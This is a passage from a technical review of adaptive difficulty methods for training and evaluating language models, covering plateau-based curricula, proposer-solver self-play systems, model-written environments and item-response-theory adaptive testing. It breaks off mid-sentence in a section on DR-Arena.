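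*Actor-Curator* (2026) introduced a newer method and compared it with this bandit, PCL and uniform sampling. The new method usually reached the highest peak validation score within the first 100 training steps. This measure favors fast learning, so a method that starts slowly but finishes higher could rank lower.

### Moving on when progress stops

Most threshold loops need someone to choose the pass mark in advance. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, moved to harder problems when progress on the current ones stopped. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The policy attempted each problem eight times, and a problem contributed to training only if the number of correct attempts fell in the active band:

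| Difficulty band | Correct attempts out of eight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5–7 |
| 2 | 4–6 |
| 3 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 2–4 |
| 5 | 1–3 |

Neighbouring bands overlap, so a promotion replaces only some of the problems. The loop remeasures success rates as the policy changes, and a problem can move between bands during training.

To detect a plateau, the researchers set aside 128 diagnostic problems for each band, based on the starting model's success rates. The policy never trained on these. The rule works as follows:

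1. After every 50 updates, test the policy on the active band's diagnostic problems, with eight attempts at each.
2. Count a score as a new best only if it beats the previous best by more than 1.07 percentage points.
3. If the next two tests bring no new best, end the stage.
4. Go back to the best checkpoint and continue from there in the next band.

The margin of 1.07 points came from testing one unchanged model ten times on the same problems. About 95% of the differences between pairs of scores were no larger than this.

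The plateau rule allowed promotions that a 90% threshold would have blocked. Two of the three runs passed 90% on the first band's diagnostic problems, but none scored above 84.4% on the second band's. The drawback is that a policy can plateau before it is ready for harder problems.

The researchers ran each method with the same three random seeds. The starting model scored 61.4% on the GSM8K test, and the average scores after training were:

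| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| Third band throughout | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Staged bands, best checkpoint in the fourth band | 65.9% |
| Staged bands, after 100 more updates in the fifth band | 64.1% |

Training only on medium-band problems did no better than standard GRPO, even though those problems produce the largest updates. The staged method reached the highest score in all three runs. Its lead over the fixed easy-to-hard order was 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points, or about 3, 5 and 19 of the 1,319 test problems. Three runs are too few to be confident of such a small difference.

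Li and colleagues chose checkpoints in a way that favoured the other methods. They reported each baseline at its best score on the test itself, which tends to overstate a method's performance, but chose the staged method's checkpoint using only the diagnostic problems. The staged method also had fewer training problems, 6,833 instead of 7,473, because the rest were set aside. The researchers therefore describe the results as comparisons of whole procedures. They tested only one small model and one benchmark.

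All three runs lost between 1.3 and 2.2 points after moving to the fifth band, which the researchers take as evidence that the problems had become too hard. Longer training is another possible cause. In two of the runs, another 100 updates in the fourth band had already lowered the score on that band's diagnostic problems, by 9 and 12 points. The loop discarded those updates when it returned to the best checkpoint, but they show that the policy could get worse without moving to harder problems. Test scores after these extra updates would help separate the effect of harder problems from that of longer training.

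### How problems change difficulty during training

Li and colleagues also tracked 1,495 of the training problems during a standard GRPO run, making 32 attempts at each problem at 14 checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. Of the 270 problems that started in the medium band, with success rates from 37.5% to 62.5%, only 56 were in that band at the end. The final medium band had 160 problems, and 104 of them had started outside it.

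Individual problems didn't always get steadily easier. The researchers found that success rates reversed direction at least once on 53% of problems, counting only changes of at least 12.5 points between checkpoints. Many of these reversals could be due to chance. For a problem with a 50% success rate, the difference between two estimates from 32 attempts each has a standard error of 12.5 points. When only changes of at least 25 points are counted, the share of problems with a reversal drops to 5%.

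The order of the problems was more stable than their success rates. The rank correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This may explain why the fixed easy-to-hard order worked well despite outdated ratings. At step 5,500, the original ratings gave the next 500 problems in that order an average success rate of 40%, but the current policy solved them 56% of the time. A rule that moves through an ordered pool can tolerate older ratings better than one that selects a narrow band, which needs up-to-date success rates. This gives some support to Shi and colleagues' method, which rates each problem only once.

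### Experiments that found no benefit

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles. They compared random order with several fixed schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, using the same number of updates for each. The tests included problems harder than any in training. No schedule consistently beat random order, with either reinforcement learning or training on worked solutions. For example, before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 3% of arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27% when trained in random order and 28% when trained from easy to hard.

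A random mixture may work well because it already includes easy problems. On another type of problem, the same model solved 4% of those with ten quantities to combine before training and 94% after, whether the training order was random or easy-to-hard. Learning on the easier problems presumably made the harder ones solvable without a scheduled increase in difficulty.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training in stages could be worse than training on a mixture of tasks. They trained a small model, with 107 million parameters, on computer-generated stories about people and objects, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, every method used the same total number of tasks. An even mixture gave the best results, followed by three stages from easy to hard, and then six stages.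 They suggest that each change of stage makes the model forget some earlier skills and use part of its training to adapt to the new tasks.

These two studies are evidence against ordering tasks by a fixed timetable. They don't test raising difficulty when scores pass a threshold, and Mordig and colleagues deliberately avoided schedules that depend on performance. A threshold can at least prevent training from changing stages before the policy has made progress. Mixing in earlier levels, as Zeng and colleagues do with their four-level window, may also reduce forgetting.

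Two student projects at Stanford tested thresholds on Countdown, with 100 training steps in each run. In *Adaptive Curriculum RL via LLM-Guided Complexity Scoring*, the policy moved from easy to medium to hard problems each time its recent success rate passed 70%. It scored 60.6% when a language model had sorted the problems by difficulty, compared with 55.1% for random order. When simple rules, such as the count of numbers in a problem, had sorted them, it scored 55.6% and never reached the hard group. The other project tried six versions of a threshold scheduler, which scored from 45.9% to 50.1%, compared with 47.4% for random order and 52.1% for a fixed schedule. That test had only 50 problems, so neither project is strong evidence. The first does illustrate how a poor difficulty rating can stop a threshold loop from moving to harder tasks.

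### When adaptation should help

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the combined difficulty of a curriculum's stages must be no greater, up to constant factors, than the difficulty of learning the final task directly for the curriculum to save attempts. Difficulty reflects how rarely the starting policy produces a correct solution.

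Suppose a policy solves the final task once in 10,000 attempts. A curriculum with four stages might give it a one-in-ten chance at the start of each stage, provided it has learned the previous one. It would then need about 40 attempts in total to succeed once at every stage, instead of 10,000 on the final task. Stages nearly as hard as the final task would save few attempts or none.

The theorem compares a curriculum with training on the final task alone, but most experiments use a random mixture as the baseline. A mixture with enough easy problems can provide some of the same benefit as a curriculum. This would explain why adaptation clearly beat a range of 0 to 100 in sorting, where most problems were unsuitable, while ordering made little difference in Mordig and colleagues' experiments. It also fits the bandit's larger gains with the weaker of two models.

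The case for adjusting difficulty is therefore strongest when a generator can produce many levels and nobody knows which ones suit the policy. But the direct tests of score-driven rules used models with at most seven billion parameters, mostly on puzzles and mathematics. None compared such a rule with a fixed range tuned separately for each environment, using the same number of GPU-hours for both.

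## How can a model write the next tasks?

A language model can write tasks of almost any kind and can base a new task on a mistake the policy has just made, whereas a program such as the sorting generator can vary only what its designer made adjustable. But a language model can also write a question with no answer, supply a wrong answer, or make a question wordier without making it harder. A loop that uses model-written tasks therefore needs a reliable source of answers and a way to measure how hard each task is.

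### Rewriting tasks that are too easy or too hard

The smallest change is to keep the existing tasks and have a model edit them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did this while training agents to operate a computer, play a text-based game and write code. A second language model, the reward model, judges each step of an attempt. If the policy's success rate on a task is above 80% or below 20%, the loop does the following:

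1. Summarise the steps that the reward model marked as possible errors.
2. Give the summary to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which writes a harder version of the task if the success rate was above 80% and an easier one if it was below 20%.
3. Have the policy attempt the new version.
4. Accept a harder version only if its success rate is lower than the original's but above 20%. Accept an easier version only if its success rate is higher than the original's but below 80%.

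Suppose the policy completes a task in the text-based game in seven of eight attempts (87.5%), so the model writes a harder version. The new version replaces the original if the policy completes it in two to six of eight attempts. The loop rejects the new version as too hard if the policy succeeds only once (12.5%), and rejects it after seven or eight successes because the success rate hasn't fallen.

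In one game task, the policy always found the object it needed but spent most of its steps searching, so the task-writing model replaced the object with one that appears less often. In another case, an agent failed every attempt at a computer task. The reward model identified two mistakes, and the rewritten instructions included tips for avoiding them.

The acceptance test keeps out most impossible tasks, because the policy has to solve a new version at least some of the time. When Wang and colleagues gave the accepted tasks to a much stronger model, it solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts. This result doesn't prove that the verifiers are correct, since a verifier that accepts wrong answers would also record successes.

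The test is less reliable at detecting whether a new version is really harder. Suppose the policy has a true success rate of 90% on both a task and a rewrite that changes only the wording. If the original scored eight out of eight, the rewrite needs between two and seven successes to be accepted, which happens 57% of the time. Replacing a task with an equivalent one does little harm, but the number of accepted rewrites then overstates how much the tasks have changed. The coding tasks had 32 attempts each, which makes this error less likely.

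Changing a task's goal also requires a new verifier. For coding, the model wrote new unit tests, which are small programs that check a solution. For computer tasks, the model could add or remove hints, but a new goal needed new verifier files, which the researchers prepared in advance for 47 of the 230 training tasks.

One system already trained the policy and the reward model together. Adding the rewriting step improved its policy in all seven comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. On kinds of computer task that were absent from training, success rose from 20.0% to 21.3%, or about two more tasks out of 139. The reward model also became more accurate, which may explain part of the policy's improvement. A reward model can learn little about which steps matter if every attempt at a task ends the same way.

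### A proposer, a solver and a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without a starting collection of tasks. One language model acts as both the *proposer*, which writes the tasks, and the *solver*, which attempts them. Each task concerns a short Python program, its input and its output, and comes in one of three types:

- *Deduction*: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
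- *Abduction*: it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it.
- *Induction*: it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

For example, if a program doubles a number and adds one, a deduction task might give the input 3, for which the answer is 7. An abduction task might give the output 7, and an induction task might give the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 5.

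The proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to find the output, so the proposer never has to supply the answer. The interpreter also does the admission check, which requires the program to run without errors, return something, avoid a list of risky software packages and give the same output twice. Two runs can't catch every program with a random result, because one that returns a coin toss will pass half the time. The interpreter also grades the solver. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input, so any input that gives the right output counts as correct.

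The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. Two successes out of eight earn the proposer 0.75, and six earn it 0.25. This may seem to favour tasks that the solver can hardly ever do, but the solver often fails every attempt at such a task, which earns nothing. If a task has a true success rate of p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward is

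(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26%. The reward therefore favours considerably harder tasks than a 50% target would.

The loop starts from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model builds an initial set of tasks from it. In later rounds, the proposer's prompt contains a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

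Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way, without using tasks from the tests or from human-written datasets, raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the previous best, which had trained on human-written problems.

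However, the two started from different models. The previous best, ORZ, started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, reaching an average of 48.6. Absolute Zero reached about 46.8 from the same model. That is close for a method with no human-written problems, but the lead depends on the choice of starting model. The coding model and the general-purpose model had almost the same average before training (40.2 and 39.8), but Absolute Zero raised the coding model's average by about ten points and the other's by about seven. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since both starting models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

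### Answers by majority vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a proposer to write mathematics problems in ordinary language and used the solver's own answers as labels. The proposer and the solver start as two copies of the same model. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

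reward = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

This is highest when half of the answers match. The rewards in the two systems compare as follows, for ten attempts:

| Attempts counted as correct | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition. If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are very similar to one another, each loses 0.25.

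In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 candidate questions. A filter keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the improved solver.

The reward and the filter both measure whether the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the solver answers 14 four times, 12 three times, and three other numbers once each. The label is 14, the proposer earns a reward of 0.8, and the question passes the filter. Training then rewards the solver for answering 14 and gives it nothing for the correct answer. An ambiguous question can also earn the proposer the full reward if half of the answers follow one reading and half follow another.

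Three rounds of training still improved the solver. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general reasoning benchmarks. These are gains of 7.4 and 4.8 points, although the gains in the paper's abstract are 6.49 and 7.54.

The researchers also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer, which shows how much adapting the questions helped. The four-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 in mathematics this way, achieving about a third of the full system's gain. The eight-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6 to 52.1, compared with 53.7 for the full system, which is more than two thirds of the gain.

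The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers. The labels matched those answers for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first round's solver scored 59% on the first set of questions but 47% on the third, which confirms that the questions had become harder.

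A second check, with Gemini supplying the correct answers, put accuracy at 71%, 56% and 49% over the three rounds. GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply in both checks. By the third round, training was rewarding a wrong answer on between a third and a half of the questions.

This decline follows from the design, because the proposer has to write harder questions as the solver improves to keep the solver's answers divided, and the majority answer is less likely to be right on a harder question. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the interpreter calculates the output of a difficult program as reliably as that of an easy one.

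The solver improved during the first three rounds despite wrong labels, although its score fell in the fourth. The filter may be one reason for the improvement, because it removes questions on which the solver's answers vary widely and the majority answer is least reliable. Turning the filter off lowered the average score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning. Using separate models for the two roles also helped. When one model filled both roles, label accuracy in the first round was 63% instead of 71%, and the mathematics score declined from the second round on.

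### Adding a few human examples

In both systems, the proposer's ideas come only from the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small set of human-written examples to R-Zero's design, using 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600). Each time the proposer writes a question, it gets between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. When it gets none, it is free to try something unrelated to them.

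The solver trains on human-written and generated questions, with extra weight on the human-written ones. Both kinds must pass the same filter, which keeps questions with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7. With eight attempts per question, that means three, four or five correct answers.

These are the average scores on nine reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
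| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, while the smaller one was 3.6 points behind. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 5% without generated questions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain over R-Zero came from training on good human data. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the larger model's average by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning, according to the results table, though the paper's text gives smaller drops.

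The examples also give developers some control over what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew all the human examples from one subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. The answers to the generated questions still come from the solver's majority vote, so human examples don't solve the labelling problem.

### Taking answers from a search engine

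*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) connects the loop to Wikipedia through a search engine. The proposer searches for passages and uses them to write a factual question and its answer. Some questions take several steps, or *hops*. For example, the solver must find out who directed a film before it can find the director's birthplace. The proposer's instructions require the passages to support every hop and the final answer.

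The solver, which can also search, makes five attempts at each question. If k of them match the proposer's answer, and k is from 1 to 4, the proposer's reward for difficulty is (5 − k)/4, so one match earns 1 and four earn 0.25. This is Absolute Zero's rule on a different scale. With five attempts, the expected reward is highest for questions with a success rate of about 33%.

Measuring difficulty takes a lot of compute when every attempt involves several searches. Standard GRPO compares several questions written from the same starting prompt, so four questions with four attempts each would take 4 + 16 = 20 rollouts. Yue and colleagues have the model write one question per prompt and compare its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops, which takes 1 + 5 = 6 rollouts.

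On seven question-answering benchmarks, Dr. Zero's three-billion-parameter solver gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time on average. Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions, scored 32.7%, and a version of R-Zero with access to the same search engine scored 25.6%. At seven billion parameters, the averages were 37.2% for Dr. Zero and 38.4% for Search-R1. Dr. Zero did better than Search-R1 on single-hop questions but usually worse on questions with several hops. On MuSiQue, a particularly hard multi-hop benchmark, the larger Dr. Zero model scored 10.4% and Search-R1 scored 16.8%.

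The improvement levelled off quickly. The smaller model's average was 30.4% after the first round, 31.9% after the second and 32.6% after the third. The larger model's average rose from 36.6% to 37.2%, then fell to 36.0%. The headline result for the larger model is slightly inflated because it comes from the second round, its best on the same benchmarks.

Searching gives the proposer better information than its own memory, but the proposer can still misread a passage or write a question with several valid answers. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. A question with a wrong answer usually gets no reward for difficulty, because none of the five attempts match it. But if one attempt makes the same mistake as the proposer, the question gets the maximum reward. Searching makes this problem less common, but doesn't prevent it the way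 computing the answer with an interpreter does.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

A request for a short story or personal advice has no correct answer to compute, find or vote on. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model, a judge, to score the solver's responses from 0 to 1. The proposer gets a higher reward when the average score is low, with a penalty for repetition. A low average could mean that the task is hard or that it makes no sense. The loop therefore trains the solver on the tasks with the largest spread of scores, because the spread is zero when every response to a task is equally bad.

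A judge that never changes may eventually be unable to tell the solver's good responses from its better ones. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge as well, on pairs of responses to the same task. Having the judge choose the better response would reinforce its own biases, so they decide the order from how each response came about:

- The solver's response ranks above the proposer's response to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
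- A response that the two models assemble from answers to smaller parts of the task ranks above one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

These assumptions were often wrong early in training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two responses in each pair and excluded ties. It preferred the solver's response to the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the responses assembled from parts only 21% of the time in the first round, so nearly four in five of those pairs trained the judge to rank the worse response higher. That rate passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, probably because the solver had become good enough to answer the parts reliably.

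Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds. The table gives its average scores on benchmarks with and without checkable answers:

| Training | Checkable answers | No checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a judge that also trains | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge added 1.7 points on the first group of benchmarks and 4.4 on the second. The comparison with R-Zero is less even, because J-Zero's judge starts as an eight-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data, and R-Zero has no such help. The judge therefore brings in outside information about what makes a good response, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as starting from zero data. The version with a fixed judge already beat R-Zero on both groups.

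### Writing whole environments

In all these systems, a model has to write every new question separately. It could instead write a whole environment, which can produce any number of problems. Zeng and colleagues tried this with leading language models before deciding to build their 400 environments by hand. Without human help, they found it hard to keep the wording of the problems unambiguous, to make the generator produce valid and varied problems efficiently, and to make the verifier handle the many forms an answer can take. The models also had trouble designing problems that, like Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve.

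Later projects check the model's work in several stages. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics and had it write eight environments for each. The same model reviewed the code, checking, for instance, whether the verifier could test an answer by calculation instead of comparing it with a stored one. It then read sample questions from each level, looking for unclear wording and loopholes that would let a solver skip the reasoning. Environments that failed got one revision and a second review.

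In the last stage, the model attempted problems at all five difficulty levels, and the researchers kept an environment only if the model's success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This directly checks that higher levels are harder for the model, which Zeng and colleagues' logical ordering of levels doesn't do. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 passed every stage.

This test removes environments that Claude could solve at every level or at none, but some of those it found easy might have been useful for the much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because Claude is the author, reviewer and test subject, it may also miss its own misunderstandings.

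Even so, training on 16,000 problems from these environments raised the policy's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2. Some of the topics came from that benchmark, which may have helped, but the score on GSM8K, which was not a source of topics, also rose from 82.3 to 91.4. He et al. used a fixed set of problems spread across the difficulty levels, so the result supports writing environments automatically but doesn't test it in a loop that raises the difficulty when scores pass a threshold.

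Tasks for software agents are harder to produce because the instructions, files and tests all have to match. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites these together with a reference solution, and admits a task only if that solution earns full reward on the new tests. This shows that the task is possible, but not that the tests match the instructions, since tests that accepted every answer would also pass this check. CLI-Gym, described in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, instead has agents deliberately break a working system, so a working state is known to exist.

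*AutoGym* (2026) warns that the difficulty of tasks written in a single pass is often "largely cosmetic", meaning that the wording is convoluted but a similar model can easily solve the problem. Measuring success rates, as in *RLAnything* and *ReSyn*, catches many of these cases.

Broken tasks are a more serious problem for a threshold loop. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments could be completed. Simple rule-based checks and a single review by a language model each missed many of the faults. If a loop used those tasks equally often, a perfect policy would average a 48.6% success rate and would reach a 90% promotion threshold only by luck. A rule that targets a 50% success rate would lower the difficulty, even though the policy could already solve every working task.

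## How do evaluations choose harder follow-up tests?

In an evaluation, the loop uses the scores only to choose the next questions, so that each answer reveals as much as possible about the model. Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, which wastes effort on hundreds that a strong model is almost certain to get right or a weak model has no real chance of solving.

*Computerized adaptive testing*, which education researchers developed for exams, chooses each question based on the answers so far. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

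### Finding the most informative question

The test needs to know how hard each question is before it begins. *Item response theory* estimates this from the answers of earlier test-takers. In a common version, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each test-taker has an ability θ:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Washbourne and colleagues used to find the 50% level in each training environment. A model's chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and the discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. If a is 0.5, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so an answer is much weaker evidence of which model is stronger.

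Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models. They first estimated a and b for the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. Testing a new model then works as follows:

1. Estimate its ability from the answers so far, by finding the value of θ that best explains them, given a starting assumption about which abilities are likely.
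2. For each unused question, calculate the *Fisher information* at that ability, which is a² × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer.
3. Ask the question with the most information.
4. Repeat until the test reaches its question limit or the estimate is precise enough.

As with GRPO, the term p(1 − p) is largest for questions with a 50% success rate. But it is also multiplied by the square of the discrimination, a. If the estimated ability is 0, a question with b = 0 and a = 1 gives 0.25 units of information. A harder question with b = 0.5 and a = 2 gives about 0.79, even though the model has only a 27% chance of answering it correctly.

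The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 11 units of information, which requires 44 questions that give 0.25 units each, or about 14 that give 0.79 each.

### How much adaptive testing saves

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on saved versions of six models from different points in their initial training. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. They also added up the changes in score from one saved version to the next and divided the total by the overall improvement. A score that rose steadily would get about 1 on this second measure, and lower is better on both:

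| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions | Variation, 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability instead of counting correct answers produced much of the improvement in ranking, while choosing questions adaptively did the most to make scores steadier. With 500 questions, the three methods ranked models about equally well, so adaptive testing helps most when the test is short. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, adaptive testing ranked models better and gave steadier scores than random sampling, with one-fiftieth as many questions.

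Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong official answer, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. The method rarely selects such questions because they often have low discrimination, meaning that stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to give the official answer.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports similar savings with a system called ATLAS. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ability estimates from 41 questions differed from those from the full question bank by 0.157 on average. But ATLAS used the results of more than 3,400 models to calibrate each benchmark, so the savings depend on extensive earlier testing.

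*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adaptive testing could reproduce safety benchmarks' rankings of ten models left out of the calibration. Wherever adaptive testing could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, it used at least 80% fewer questions. The largest reduction was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024, which would leave about six of its 5,694 questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which is based on a separate set of evaluations, found similar reductions.

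Although six questions can produce a good ranking of models, they can't show which of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories a model handles badly. A developer could use the short test to see whether a new version is safer overall, but would still need the full test to find out what to fix.

Adaptive selection also can't make a test harder than its hardest questions. If none of the 102 calibration models solved a group of questions, the method gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model will soon reach that group, and the difficulty ratings then don't show which of those questions are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

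### Writing harder questions during the test

An evaluator can get past this limit by writing new questions, but then has to establish their correct answers and difficulty. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) establishes the answers by transforming existing multiple-choice questions with fixed logical rules. If B is the only correct option, for example, then "B or C is true" and "D is not true" are both correct, and a program can work this out without a language model. Harder versions use more of these combinations. On MMLU, the transformation lowered accuracy from about 90% to 43%.

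With this method, 15 to 25 adaptively chosen questions reportedly measure ability as precisely as a fixed set of 60. The method calculates each question's difficulty mainly from the length and structure of one model's reasoning, and its discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones) from the logical rules used, instead of estimating both from many models' answers. If those values are wrong, the ability estimate will be less precise than its standard error indicates. Adding logic to the original questions also changes what the test measures, since a model may know the original answer and still get the combined question wrong.

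#### JudgeAgent

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, have GPT-4.1 conduct something like an interview. The model under test first answers three questions from an existing benchmark. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium and 2 if it is hard, and questions without a label count as medium. The average over all questions so far sets the level of the next round:

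- 0.5 or less leads to easy questions;
- more than 0.5 and up to 1 leads to medium questions;
- more than 1 leads to hard questions.

A model that gets two of three unlabelled questions right averages exactly 1, so its next questions are medium difficulty. A model that gets all three right averages 1.5 and moves to hard questions. If it then gets three hard questions wrong, its average over the six falls to 0.75 and it returns to medium. The evaluation runs at most three rounds after the benchmark questions.

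GPT-4.1 writes the new questions from linked passages in the benchmark's reference texts. The prompt defines easy questions as asking for a fact in the text, medium questions as needing a basic inference, and hard questions as needing complex analysis. Because these definitions aren't based on measured success rates, a "hard" question may be easy for a particular model.

To validate the system, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write suggestions based on each interview, gave them to the model and asked the original benchmark questions again. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, and the other three models gained between 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points. On a set of questions about news articles, the suggestions led Qwen3 to correct its answers to 17% of the questions but to change right answers to wrong ones on another 11%.

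The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. It shows that GPT-4.1 could give useful advice after the interview, but not that the interview measured the model's ability accurately. Advice about the relevant concepts could help even if every follow-up question had been at the wrong level.

#### Agent-Testing Agent

*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a system that tests conversational agents, such as one that plans holidays. The system reads the agent's code, questions its developer and searches for published problems with similar agents. It uses this information to list likely weaknesses, then simulates users who probe each one. For example, the agent might mishandle impossible requests, such as a trip that no budget airline could provide at the user's price.

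Difficulty runs from 1 to 10, starting at 5.5, and a language model grades each conversation on a scale of 1 to 10. The formula for the next difficulty simplifies to:

proposed difficulty = old difficulty + 3 × tanh((score − 5.5) / 4)

The difficulty must stay between 1 and 10. If the first conversation scores 8 out of 10, the difficulty rises by about 1.7, from 5.5 to 7.2. The tanh function limits large jumps, as it does in AdaRFT's rule.

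From the second conversation on, the system takes a weighted average of all proposals so far. Conversations with scores near 5.5 count more, because Komoravolu and Mrini consider very high or low scores less reliable guides to where the agent starts to fail. If the second conversation, at difficulty 7.2, scores only 4 out of 10, its proposal is 6.1, and the weighted average with the first proposal is about 6.5.

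Each weakness gets three conversations by default, and the final difficulty becomes the agent's score for that weakness. With so few conversations, one lucky result can change the score considerably. The language model that designs a test also grades the conversation. Komoravolu and Mrini found this crucial because grading depends on the purpose of the test, but if the model bases the test on a wrong interpretation of the agent's job, it will probably repeat the mistake when grading.

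The system and ten professional annotators used the same grading criteria to test two agents, a travel planner and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. The system found a wider variety of failures in 20 to 30 minutes, while the human study took days. This result supports using the system to look for bugs, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent that scores 7 is really better than one that scores 6.

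#### DR-Arena

*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two research agents at a time, so the follow-up question depends on how both performed. An examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, starts from a topic popular on Google, collects linked web pages into a tree, and writes questions with an adjustable depth and width. Depth is the number of steps needed to identify the subject, for example, to identify a 1989 games console from a description of its designer's earlier work. Width is the number of facts the agent has to gather, such as the battery life of that console and its competitors.

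The examiner also writes a checklist of correct facts from the pages and uses it to judge the answers. The verdict determines the next question:

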